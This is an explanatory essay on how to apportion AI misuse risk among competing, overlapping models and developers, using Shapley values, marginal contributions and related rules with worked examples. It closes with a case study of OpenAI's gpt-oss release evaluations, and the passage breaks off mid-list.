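# Dividing AI misuse risk among overlapping models and developers

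## The problem of dividing a risk that any one model could cause

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI model to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or developing a biological weapon. Several companies offer models of similar ability, so an attacker refused by one company can often go to another. This overlap makes it hard to quantify the risk from a single model. Companies and governments still want a figure because many of their rules set duties for each model separately.

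Suppose three developers each offer one model, A, B and C, and all three models would help the same attacker equally well. If at least one of them exists, attacks cause an average of 12 more units of harm a year than they would if none did. A second or third model doesn't add to the harm, since the attacker needs only one. Removing A alone would therefore prevent no harm, because the attacker would use B instead, while removing all three would prevent all 12 units. People who agree on these facts can still attribute 12, 4 or 0 units to model A, depending on whether they compare A alone with no models, divide the harm equally among the three, or count only the harm that removing A would prevent.

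The 12 units are *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over all the outcomes possible in a year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that does 12,000 units of harm comes to 12, and so do a dozen certain attacks of 1 unit each. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a model's total risk is difficult to quantify in practice because catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend on context, and that differences in risk are generally easier to measure.

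One such difference is *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, from having a model's help. If a group would succeed 2% of the time without a model and 5% of the time with one, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Uplift depends on the *baseline*, the situation used for comparison. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use for AI: human performance on the same task, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Model A gives the attacker a great deal of uplift over a world without modern AI (a pre-AI baseline) but none over a world that already contains B and C (a post-AI baseline).

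A, B and C are *substitutes* because any one of them gives the attacker what the attack requires, so a second adds little or, here, nothing. Models are *complements* when they enable more harm together than the sum of what each enables alone. Exact substitutes are probably rarer than one might expect. Williams and colleagues argue that if a company lowers its safeguards (the refusals, monitoring and access checks that keep a model from helping attackers) to match those of an equally capable rival, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may pick the famous model over the more dangerous one. The three-developer case assumes that all three conditions hold, which is why the added risk is exactly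 zero.

### Four ways to divide the 12

The function v(S) gives the expected harm in a world where only the models in the set S exist, minus the expected harm in a world with no models. The value of v is 0 for the empty set and 12 for every nonempty subset of {A, B, C}.

The notation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who gain by acting together might share the gain. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as what a coalition S of players can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. The meaning changes slightly when the players are models, because models outside S are absent and v(S) already includes whatever attackers would do without them. Shapley also requires the players to measure their gains on a single scale. Similarly, measuring harm with a single number requires someone to put deaths and stolen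 money into the same unit.

*Stand-alone risk* is the expected harm a model would add if it were the only one available. For model A, this is v({A}), or 12. It is also 12 for B and for C, so the three figures sum to 36, which is three times the expected harm from all three models together.

*Last-in marginal contribution* is the expected harm that would disappear if one model were removed and all the others stayed. For A it is v({A, B, C}) − v({B, C}), which is 12 − 12 = 0. The same holds for B and C, so the figures sum to 0. This is the ordinary counterfactual, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines as the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent. Sempere argues that this measure misleads when several parties contribute to a result. This case is an example, since the measure attributes no harm to any of the three developers, although together they cause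 12 units.

*Release-order contribution* is the expected harm a model added when it came out, given the models already available. If the order was A, B, C, then A gets v({A}) − 0 = 12, B gets v({A, B}) − v({A}) = 0, and C gets 0. These figures always sum to the total, because each subtraction starts at the level where the previous one ended. But the split depends on release order. If C had come out a week before A, C would get the whole 12 and A would get 0, even though neither model's capabilities would change.

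A model's *Shapley share* is the harm it adds, averaged over every order in which the models could have arrived, so it does not depend on the actual order. Three models can arrive in six orders, and A comes first in two of them. A adds 12 in those two orders and 0 in the other four, so its share is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. B and C each get 4 by the same calculation.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
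| Stand-alone risk | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Last-in marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release-order contribution (A, then B, then C) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley share | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The rules give different answers only because the models overlap. If each model added 12 units regardless of the others, the total would be 36 and all four rules would assign 12 to each. Some AI risks behave roughly like this. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people who use the models giving it, and that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability. Misuse is harder to divide because a single determined attacker may not need a second model.

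### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the averaging rule in 1953, in a paper since reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009). For n models, the share of model i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set S that contains model i, and |S| is the number of models in the set. The bracket is the harm that i adds when it joins the other models in S. The fraction is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly those other models come before i. For model A, the set {A} has a weight of 1/3 and a bracket of 12. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} have a weight of 1/6 each, the full set has a weight of 1/3, and all of their brackets are 0. The result is 12 × 1/3 = 4. Stand-alone risk is the bracket for the set that contains only the model, and last-in marginal contribution is the bracket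 for the full set.

Many other rules would also divide 12 into 4, 4 and 4. But by a uniqueness theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms, in every possible case. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists three axioms, and Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, divides much the same content into four.

- **Efficiency.** The shares sum to the total, v of the full set. Stand-alone risk fails this with 36 and last-in marginal contribution fails it with 0.
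- **Symmetry.** Two models that add the same harm to every set of other models get the same share. Release-order contribution fails here, since it gives identical models 12 and 0.
- **Dummy player.** A model that adds nothing to any set gets nothing. Endriss's version is slightly broader: a model that always adds exactly its stand-alone harm gets exactly that harm.
- **Additivity.** If the total is the sum of two separate harms, a model's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

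Endriss finds the case for the first three axioms convincing and remarks that some may disagree with additivity. Additivity requires that dividing harms separately and adding up the shares give the same result as pooling the harms first. Suppose the 12 units are harm from biological misuse, and there are 6 more units of harm from cyberattacks, with which A and B can each help equally well and C cannot help at all. The Shapley shares are 4, 4 and 4 for biology and 3, 3 and 0 for cyberattacks, for totals of 7, 7 and 4. Pooling the harms before dividing them gives the same totals.

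Another rule that looks just as reasonable divides each total in proportion to stand-alone risk. Applied harm by harm, it also gives 7, 7 and 4. Applied to the pooled 18 units, with stand-alone risks of 18, 18 and 12, it gives 6.75, 6.75 and 4.5. C's share rises only because the harms were pooled before the risk was divided. A regulator with separate offices for biology and cyberattacks has a practical reason to want additivity, but someone who thinks fairness means proportion to stand-alone risk has a reason to accept a rule without it.

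Shapley was concerned with sharing gains, whereas misuse produces only losses, but the mathematics is the same for both. Economists have long applied it to burdens, and Shubik's *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984) treats costs alongside benefits. One of Shapley's own examples comes close to the problem of overlapping models. In his 1967 paper, some traders each own a right glove and others each own a left glove; a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With two right gloves and one left, competition drives the price of a right glove to zero, because either owner can replace the other. The Shapley value still gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents, and the left-glove owner about 67. Shapley's reason is that traders on the crowded side have power together that they lack individually, since they could agree to hold gloves back. Developers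 of substitute models are on the crowded side. A share of 4 reflects both the fact that the risk stays the same if one developer withdraws and the fact that it disappears if all three do.

The shares depend on who counts as a player, which the theorem does not specify. If the developer of A bought B, dividing the risk by model would give the merged company 8 and the developer of C 4, while dividing it by company would give each 6. In a farming model with many small landowners, Shapley found that splitting the players into smaller ones hardly changes the values when each is already small compared with the whole, but the three models here are not.

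The attacker could also be counted as a player. Harm requires both an attacker and at least one model, so in a four-player version the attacker adds 12 in every order except those where it comes first. That gives the attacker 9 units and each model 1. Dividing all 12 among the models therefore depends on a decision to treat attackers as a fixed condition rather than as players. That decision is sensible for setting safety rules, because developers can respond to rules and most attackers will not, but it is less obviously sensible for assigning blame.

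### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the dispute over these rules comes from using a single number for three purposes: to work out how much one developer's choice changes the risk, to state how much risk the industry causes as a whole, and to decide who should pay or act. One rule may not serve all three.

Suppose each model also does 3 units of good a year that no other model would do, measured on the same scale as the harm. The developer of A is considering withdrawing it, and B and C will stay available either way. Withdrawing A would give up 3 units of good and prevent no harm, so the last-in figure of 0 is the right one for this choice. A developer who mistook the Shapley share of 4 for the harm that withdrawal would prevent would weigh it against the 3 units of good, withdraw A, and leave the world 3 units worse off. Sempere may well be right that counterfactuals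 are a poor measure of credit when several parties are involved, but the right choice for a single developer still depends on what its decision would change.

The release-order figure can mislead on the same point. If A is released on 1 January and B would follow on 1 February regardless, releasing A adds only one month's expected harm, or 1 unit, even though its release-order contribution is 12 units a year. The effect is larger if A's release prompts B's developer to release B, but none of the four rules includes this influence unless someone builds it into v(S).

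For the industry as a whole, the three models together do 9 units of good and 12 of harm, so withdrawing all of them would be a gain of 3. But each developer, reasoning correctly from a last-in contribution of 0, keeps its model available, and together they produce a net loss every year. The industry's total harm is v({A, B, C}), or 12, which can be stated without dividing it among the developers. It should not be calculated by adding up figures, such as last-in contributions, that aren't meant to sum to it. Williams and colleagues describe a gradual form of the danger, in which each company judges its own small increase in risk acceptable and nobody tracks the total.

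Who should pay or act depends on fairness and incentives as well as harm, so v(S) alone is not enough to decide it. Equal shares of 4 fit the view that identical conduct deserves identical treatment. Someone who thinks opening a new route for attackers is worse than widening an old one has a reason to charge A the whole 12. One could also hold each developer answerable for the full 12, because its model alone would have been enough to cause the harm, as long as victims collect no more than 12 in total.

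Three developers can split the bill for 12 units of damage by paying 4 each, but they can't divide prevention the same way. If A and B withdraw and C stays, the harm is still 12, so a duty to withdraw prevents nothing unless it applies to all three.

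## Shares worked out for models of unequal capability

Models A, B and C were interchangeable, so withdrawing one of them changed nothing. Competing models usually differ in how much they help an attacker. When they do, withdrawing the strongest reduces the harm, but by less than its stand-alone risk. For example, consider three hypothetical models, D, E and F, with stand-alone risks of 2, 6 and 10 units a year.

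### When attackers use the strongest model

This example assumes that attackers always use the most helpful model available and gain nothing from adding a weaker one. v(S) is then the largest stand-alone risk in S, so v({D, E}) is 6 and v({D, E, F}) is 10. The three models together add 10, although their stand-alone risks sum to 18.

Airports face the same calculation when they charge for a runway. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the smaller ones, so a runway for a group of aircraft costs as much as one for the largest aircraft alone. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) gives an easy way to calculate Shapley shares for costs of this kind. The method matches a rule that someone had already proposed for landing charges.

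The method cuts the total harm into slices and divides each slice equally among the models strong enough to cause it. Any of the three models could cause the first 2 units of harm, so each is assigned a third of them. The next 4 units require a model at least as strong as E, so E and F share them equally, 2 each. Only F can cause the last 4 units, so F is assigned all of them.

| Slice of harm | Divided among | D | E | F |
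|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 units | D, E, F | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 to 6 units | E, F | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 units | F | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley share | | 0.67 | 2.67 | 6.67 |

This gives the Shapley value because each slice is a small version of the 12-unit case. The models strong enough for a slice are interchangeable within it, so efficiency and symmetry require equal shares. A model too weak for the slice adds nothing to it and gets nothing. By additivity, each model's total is the sum of its shares across the slices. Averaging over the six arrival orders gives the same answer for F. It adds 10 in the two orders where it comes first, 8 in the one where it follows D alone, and 4 in the other three, for a total of 40 and an average of 6.67.

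For n models with stand-alone risks c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, and c₀ = 0, the share of model i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{c_k-c_{k-1}}{n-k+1}$$

The formula needs only one figure per model because it assumes that attackers use the strongest model. Without that assumption, an analyst dividing harm among ten models would have to estimate v for 1,023 sets of them.

| Rule | D | E | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
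| Stand-alone risk | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Last-in marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Release-order contribution (D, then E, then F) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Release-order contribution (F first) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share | 0.67 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 10 |

F's last-in contribution is 4 because attackers who lose F fall back on E. Its Shapley share is higher by 2.67, which is its part of the harm that attackers could cause anyway with E or D. If D and E were open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, an analyst might treat them as fixed and leave them out of the list of players. F's figure would then be 4 under all four rules.

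The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle whether the Shapley value is the only defensible division here, because it concerns rules that must work in every possible case, and a regulator might face only cases like this one. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* weakens this objection by showing that properties that seem natural for runway costs in particular also lead to the Shapley value alone. But one can reject those properties. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which concerns responsibility for the answers to database queries, argues that axioms designed for distributing wealth don't rule out other measures of responsibility.

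One alternative is the Tijs value, which *Cost allocation problems on highways with grouped users* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Davila-Pena and Casas-Méndez, 2023) applies to motorway tolls. In a case like this one, it assigns each model the harm that only that model can cause, then divides the rest in proportion to how much of it each model could have caused. F gets its 4 units, and D, E and F split the remaining 6 in the ratio 2 to 6 to 6. Their total shares are 0.86, 2.57 and 6.57, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters here.

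The choice between the Shapley share and the last-in contribution matters more, particularly if developers have to pay according to their figures. If F's developer strengthens its safeguards and F's stand-alone risk falls from 10 to 8, the total and F's Shapley share both fall by 2, so the developer's saving equals the harm prevented. If E's developer instead cuts E's risk from 6 to 4, the total stays at 10 because attackers are using F, but E's share falls from 2.67 to 1.67 and F's rises from 6.67 to 7.67. E's developer then pays 1 unit less, and F's developer 1 unit more, because of a change that prevents no harm this year. There is some case for this transfer, since E's precautions would matter if F were no longer available, but it rewards insurance rather than a present reduction in harm.

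The leading model's Shapley share approaches its last-in contribution as the number of rivals grows. If nine models each had a stand-alone risk of 6 and F had 10, F's Shapley share would be 6/10 + 4, or 4.6. With ninety-nine such rivals it would be 4.06, close to F's last-in contribution of 4. The rivals' last-in contributions would be 0 in both cases, although their Shapley shares would add up to nearly 6 of the 10 units.

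Release-order contributions can hide the gradual build-up of risk that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose ten models are released in turn, with stand-alone risks rising from 1 unit to 10 in steps of 1. Each release adds only 1 unit, but the total reaches 10. A limit of 2 units per release would allow all ten models, and any number of later ones that continued the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the same concern about open releases. The models' Shapley shares do reflect the increase, rising from 0.1 for the weakest to 2.93 for the strongest, but even the strongest model's share is far below its stand-alone risk of 10.

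### When access is uncertain

An attacker can't always get help from the strongest model, because it may refuse, or its developer may notice the misuse and close the account. A second model then matters even if it is no better than the first, because it gives the attacker another chance.

Suppose attackers would do 16 units of harm a year if they were certain of getting help, and each of three models helps them with an independent probability of one half. With one model, the expected harm is 8. With two, the chance that both fail to help is one quarter, so the expected harm is 12. With three, it is 14. Each model's stand-alone risk is 8, for a sum of 24. In order of release, the models add 8, 4 and 2. Removing any one of the three lowers the expected harm from 14 to 12, so each has a last-in contribution of 2, and these sum to 6. The Shapley shares are 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.67 each.

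If the probabilities differ, equal division no longer works. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives a formula for networks of devices that each work with some probability, and it applies equally to models. With a harm of H and a probability pᵢ that model i helps, the share is

$$\phi_i=H\,p_i\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j t)\,dt$$

The integral can be read as if each model arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. If model i arrives at moment t, each other model j has already arrived with probability t, so the chance that j has already given the attacker what they want is pⱼt. The product is the chance that no earlier model has done so. For three models with p = 1/2, the integral is 7/12, and 16 × 1/2 × 7/12 is again about 4.67.

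If one developer tightens its safeguards so that its model's probability of helping falls from one half to one quarter, the total falls from 14 to 13. Its Shapley share falls from 4.67 to 2.33, while the other two developers' shares rise to 5.33 each. The developer's share therefore falls by 2.33 even though it prevented only 1 unit of harm, and the remaining 1.33 is added to its competitors' shares. Its last-in contribution correctly falls by the amount of harm prevented, from 2 to 1, because halving the probability halves the contribution.

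These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A trick that defeats one model's refusals may defeat another's, and a skilled attacker is probably more likely than a clumsy one to get past all of them. In the extreme case, the three models always help or refuse the same attackers, so the second and third add nothing. The total is then 8, each last-in contribution is 0 and each Shapley share is 2.67. Overlap in the models' capabilities affects the last-in contributions less if different attackers get past each model's safeguards.

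### When an attack requires two models

Suppose one model is good at finding flaws in a hospital's software and another is good at writing messages that trick staff into opening a file. An attack requires both skills and would do 10 units of harm. Either model alone adds no harm, and the two together add 10 units.

The errors are now reversed, with stand-alone risk too low and last-in contributions too high. Stand-alone risk is 0 for each model, so a company that tested its own model in isolation would find no risk. The last-in contribution is 10 for each, because removing either model prevents the attack, and these sum to 20, twice the total risk. If risk is assigned in order of release, the first model gets 0 and the second gets 10, however similarly their developers behaved. The Shapley share is 5 for each model.

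Either developer could prevent 10 units of harm by withdrawing its model, but the two figures can't be added together, because once one has withdrawn, the other's withdrawal prevents no further harm. On these numbers, there is no reason for both to give up whatever good their models do.

There is a general result behind the examples. A model's contributions diminish if it adds no more to a large set of models than to any smaller set inside it. In symbols, for all sets S ⊆ T that leave out model i,

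$$v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\;\le\;v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

Mathematicians call v *submodular* when this holds for every model, and Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues call a cost game with this property *concave*. The property makes precise the idea that models are substitutes. If we add the models one at a time, in any order, the amounts they add sum to the total. Each amount is at least as large as the model's last-in contribution, since the model joined only some of the others. The last-in contributions therefore sum to at most the total, and to less if there is any real overlap. When the inequality is reversed, v is *supermodular* or convex, the models are complements, and the last-in contributions sum to at least the total.

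| Case | Total harm | Sum of last-in contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest of 2, 6 and 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Three chances of one half at 16 | 14 | 6 |
| Two models, both required for 10 | 10 | 20 |

A set of models can contain both relationships. Suppose a third company releases a model that is as good at finding software flaws as the existing flaw-finding model. The attack now requires the message-writing model and either of the other two, which is Shapley's glove market with harm in place of money. The last-in contributions are 10 for the message-writing model and 0 for each flaw-finding model. They sum to the total of 10 even though each model's contribution depends on the others, so a matching sum doesn't show that the models don't interact. The Shapley shares are 6.67 for the message-writing model and 1.67 for each flaw-finding model.

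### Counting models or counting developers

A company usually offers several models at once, such as a large version, a cheaper one, one for programmers and last year's model. So the choice between dividing risk by model and dividing it by company arises even without a merger. That choice changed the shares when one developer owned both A and B.

Suppose two developers have one model each, and either model is enough to cause 12 units of harm. Each developer bears 6 units. The first developer then replaces its model with three versions, each as useful to an attacker as the original. The total harm is still 12 units. If it is divided by model, each of the four models gets 3 units, so the first developer bears 9 and the second bears 3. If it is divided by developer, each still bears 6.

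Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied the same effect in markets for training data, where a seller might copy its data and pose as two sellers. They proved that when contributions diminish, a player who splits into two copies never gets a smaller total Shapley share and can get a larger one. In their example, a player who adds on average 3, 2 or 1 when joining zero, one or two others has a share of 2, which rises to 2.33 after copying. This gives a data seller a reason to split, since it is paid its share, but a developer bears its share as a burden and would want several models to count as one.

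Even that reverses when the models are complements, so that an attack needs both. In the hospital attack, the flaw-finding model and the message-writing model each had a share of 5. If the first developer releases its model in two interchangeable versions, the shares become those of the glove market, and each version gets 1.67, for a total of 3.33. The developer's share falls by a third, and the other company's rises by the same amount, although the duplicate changes nothing for the attacker.

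Last-in contributions are easier to manipulate. If a developer's model is the only one available and has a stand-alone risk of 12, its last-in contribution is also 12. If the developer then releases a second version that is just as useful to attackers, removing either version alone prevents nothing, so each version's last-in contribution is 0. Han and colleagues find the same for what they call the leave-one-out value. To avoid rewarding duplication, a rule that compares each new model with everything already on the market would have to leave out the developer's own models or treat them as a single block.

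Another averaging rule, the Banzhaf value, might avoid the problem. It averages a model's added harm over all sets of other models, giving every set the same weight. Han and colleagues show that splitting a player in two leaves its total Banzhaf value unchanged. But Banzhaf values don't generally sum to the total harm. The two original models have values of 6 each. After the first developer splits its model into three versions, each of the four models has a value of 1.5, so the first developer has 4.5, the second has 1.5, and half of the 12 units are assigned to neither.

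The *Owen value* addresses this problem by applying the Shapley value twice, first among groups of players and then among the members of each group. With developers as the groups, each developer gets 6 of the 12 units, and the first developer's 6 are split into 2 for each version. In this example no share is negative, and the shares add up to the full total. *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees* (Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado, 1997) applied the method to airport landing fees, treating each airline's aircraft as a group.

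Dividing risk into slices also works for models of unequal capability. Suppose one company owns models D and F, with stand-alone risks of 2 and 10, and another owns model E, with a stand-alone risk of 6.

- The first 2 units divide into 1 for each company. D and F then take 0.5 each from their company's unit.
- The next 4 units divide into 2 for E and 2 for F.
- The last 4 go to F.

D bears 0.5, F bears 6.5 and E bears 3. Together D and F bear 7, down from 7.33 when the shares went by model, and E's owner bears the extra third of a unit. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove, for road tolls with this structure, that a merger never raises the merged groups' joint bill. It lowers the bill whenever at least two of the merging groups and someone outside the merger use the same stretch of road. For developers, the corresponding condition is that two merging companies and an outside company could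 all cause the same harm. So the Owen value stops a company from changing its burden by relabelling its models, but companies that merge can still shift some of their burden to competitors.

It also requires someone to decide which group each model belongs to, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. Three versions that one company sells are easy to group. But if a second company modifies an open-weight model and publishes the result, one could count the new version as the original developer's, the second company's, or shared between them.

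### Shapley values over the parts of an attack

Analysts of AI misuse already use Shapley values, but for a different purpose. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable organisations. In each model, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The players in their Shapley calculation are these four factors, and the calculation does not distinguish one company's AI from another's.

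The researchers estimated every factor at three levels: a baseline with little or no AI, the AI available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system able to complete every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models prompted to act as experts. The Shapley calculation then divided the change from the baseline among the four factors.

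Murray and colleagues used logarithms in the calculation because the factors multiply. Suppose AI multiplies three factors by 2, 4 and 6, so that a harm of 1 unit becomes 48. Doubling the first factor adds 1 unit if the others are still at their baseline but 24 if they have already risen. Without logarithms, the Shapley shares of the 47-unit increase are 10, 17 and 20. Dehez worked out this result, and *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* reproduces it. With logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the first factor contributes log 2 whatever the values of the others. The three contributions are 18%, 36% and 46% of the total logarithm, compared with 21%, 36% and 43% of the increase in units. Murray and colleagues add that using logarithms avoids a known problem in which the Shapley value gives too little credit to a factor that is necessary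 for the harm.

But when every factor contributes the same amount in every order, averaging over the orders changes nothing, so the stand-alone, last-in and Shapley figures would all agree. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the amount by which that factor rose. The calculation is a sensible way to compare factors, but it does not show how well the Shapley value handles overlap. Logarithms would not separate models A, B and C either, since the second and third add nothing on any scale.

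The published percentages also don't quite meet the usual requirement that shares sum to the total. AI can lower a factor as well as raise it, so the researchers divided each contribution by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. If one factor quadruples and another halves, the harm doubles, and the percentages are 67 and −33. Their absolute values sum to 100, but the percentages themselves sum to about 33.

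None of the four factors stood out as the main driver across the nine scenarios. A factor could be crucial in one scenario and unimportant or negative in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Murray and colleagues then divided the probability of success among the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Five steps had more influence than the others: gaining initial access, running malicious code, acquiring higher permissions, moving between machines, and doing the final damage. Their influence still varied a great deal, and initial access sometimes had a negative value.

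Some of the negative values seem to be artifacts of the method. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The researchers suggest this happened because the language models estimated that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, and because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario with both human and model estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

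No published study appears to use Shapley values to divide misuse risk among competing AI developers. The nearest work divides responsibility inside a single system or along a single chain of suppliers. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated economies, financial markets and social networks populated by AI agents, and asked which agents had caused a crash or similar extreme event. They treated every action by every agent as a player. To find v(S), they reran the simulation with the actions in S kept and the rest replaced by safe ones. They then added up the shares of each agent's actions. A small group of agents usually accounted for most of the risk.

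An analyst of real misuse can't rerun last year without one company's model and count the attacks, so the analyst has to base v on estimates of what attackers would have done instead. This problem arises whichever rule the analyst chooses, though last-in contributions require estimates for fewer hypothetical worlds than Shapley shares do.

Other proposals address the chain of suppliers behind one system. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a way to record how far each party in a deployment was responsible for a harmful event, and *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) splits one system's risk among its data, hardware and model. Applying such methods unchanged to competing developers would be risky. The links in a chain are often complements, because a harmful product may require the data, the trained model and the company that deploys it. Last-in contributions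 along the chain therefore tend to sum to more than the harm. Competing models are mostly substitutes, so the same calculation leaves some or all of the harm unassigned.

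## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the comparison with open models already released

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI had to judge how much harm another model would add when several similar ones were already available. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about the larger model. The first was whether an attacker could modify it to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, and a model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

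The High threshold, as OpenAI applied it, works like a limit on stand-alone risk because it doesn't depend on which rival models are available. The question about advancing open models instead concerns a release-order contribution, measured against a post-AI baseline of the open models already out. OpenAI answered no to both questions and released the models.

### What OpenAI compared

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests behind both answers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, tested gpt-oss-120b roughly as the company would release it, and a worst-case version they had made as capable as they could in biology or cybersecurity. They compared both with three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already placed o3 below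 High, so a model weaker than o3 would presumably be below High too.

The main biology comparison used four tests. The expert scores in the table are the ones OpenAI used as reference points.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
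| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

The worst-case version beat the expert score only on the first test. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but usually not by much. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The model card differs in placing o3 first on Tacit Knowledge as well, perhaps because it covers the released version of gpt-oss, while the researchers tested a near-final one.

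For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added to the hacking ability of existing open models. The release-order question therefore has an answer only for biology. In the tests, models had to solve puzzles by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software, and to attack five simulated networks from start to finish. On the professional-level puzzles, the worst-case version of gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the network attacks unaided.

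The biology comparison also changed during OpenAI's work. At first, the company looked mainly at DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests with OpenAI, in which the worst-case version averaged about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that they had advanced enough that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly move the frontier. If OpenAI had released the same model a few weeks earlier, its release-order contribution would have been larger.

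An index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides some outside support for OpenAI's conclusion. The index combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general capability. It puts gpt-oss-120b at about 141, DeepSeek R1-0528 at 142, Qwen 3 Thinking at 146 and o3 at 147. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biological capability in particular, but it provides no evidence that gpt-oss was ahead of the open models already available.

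The comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should have, because Wallace and colleagues made a worst-case version of gpt-oss but not of its rivals. Suppose worst-case gpt-oss would enable 6 units of harm a year, and its strongest open rival would enable 5 units as released but 5.8 in a worst-case version. The comparison would then suggest that gpt-oss contributes 1 unit, when the correct figure, comparing worst case with worst case, is 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst case. They also acknowledge that they may have underestimated the most gpt-oss could do, which would make its contribution look too small.

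METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted 9 of them. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. One of its more urgent requests was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR had reason to ask, since o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests used earlier, all except ProtocolQA. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short on ProtocolQA, but they cannot tell how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to call it High.

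The release-order question has a similar gap. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not "significantly" advance the frontier, but it did not say how many points would count as significant. A rule of this kind needs a limit on how much one release may add, and another developer could not tell from OpenAI's conclusion whether an advance of 5 or 15 points on these tests would be acceptable.

### Where the comparison came from

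Researchers had proposed judging open models by what they add well before gpt-oss. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing *marginal risk*, the added risk of an open model over some baseline. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, the framework has six steps:

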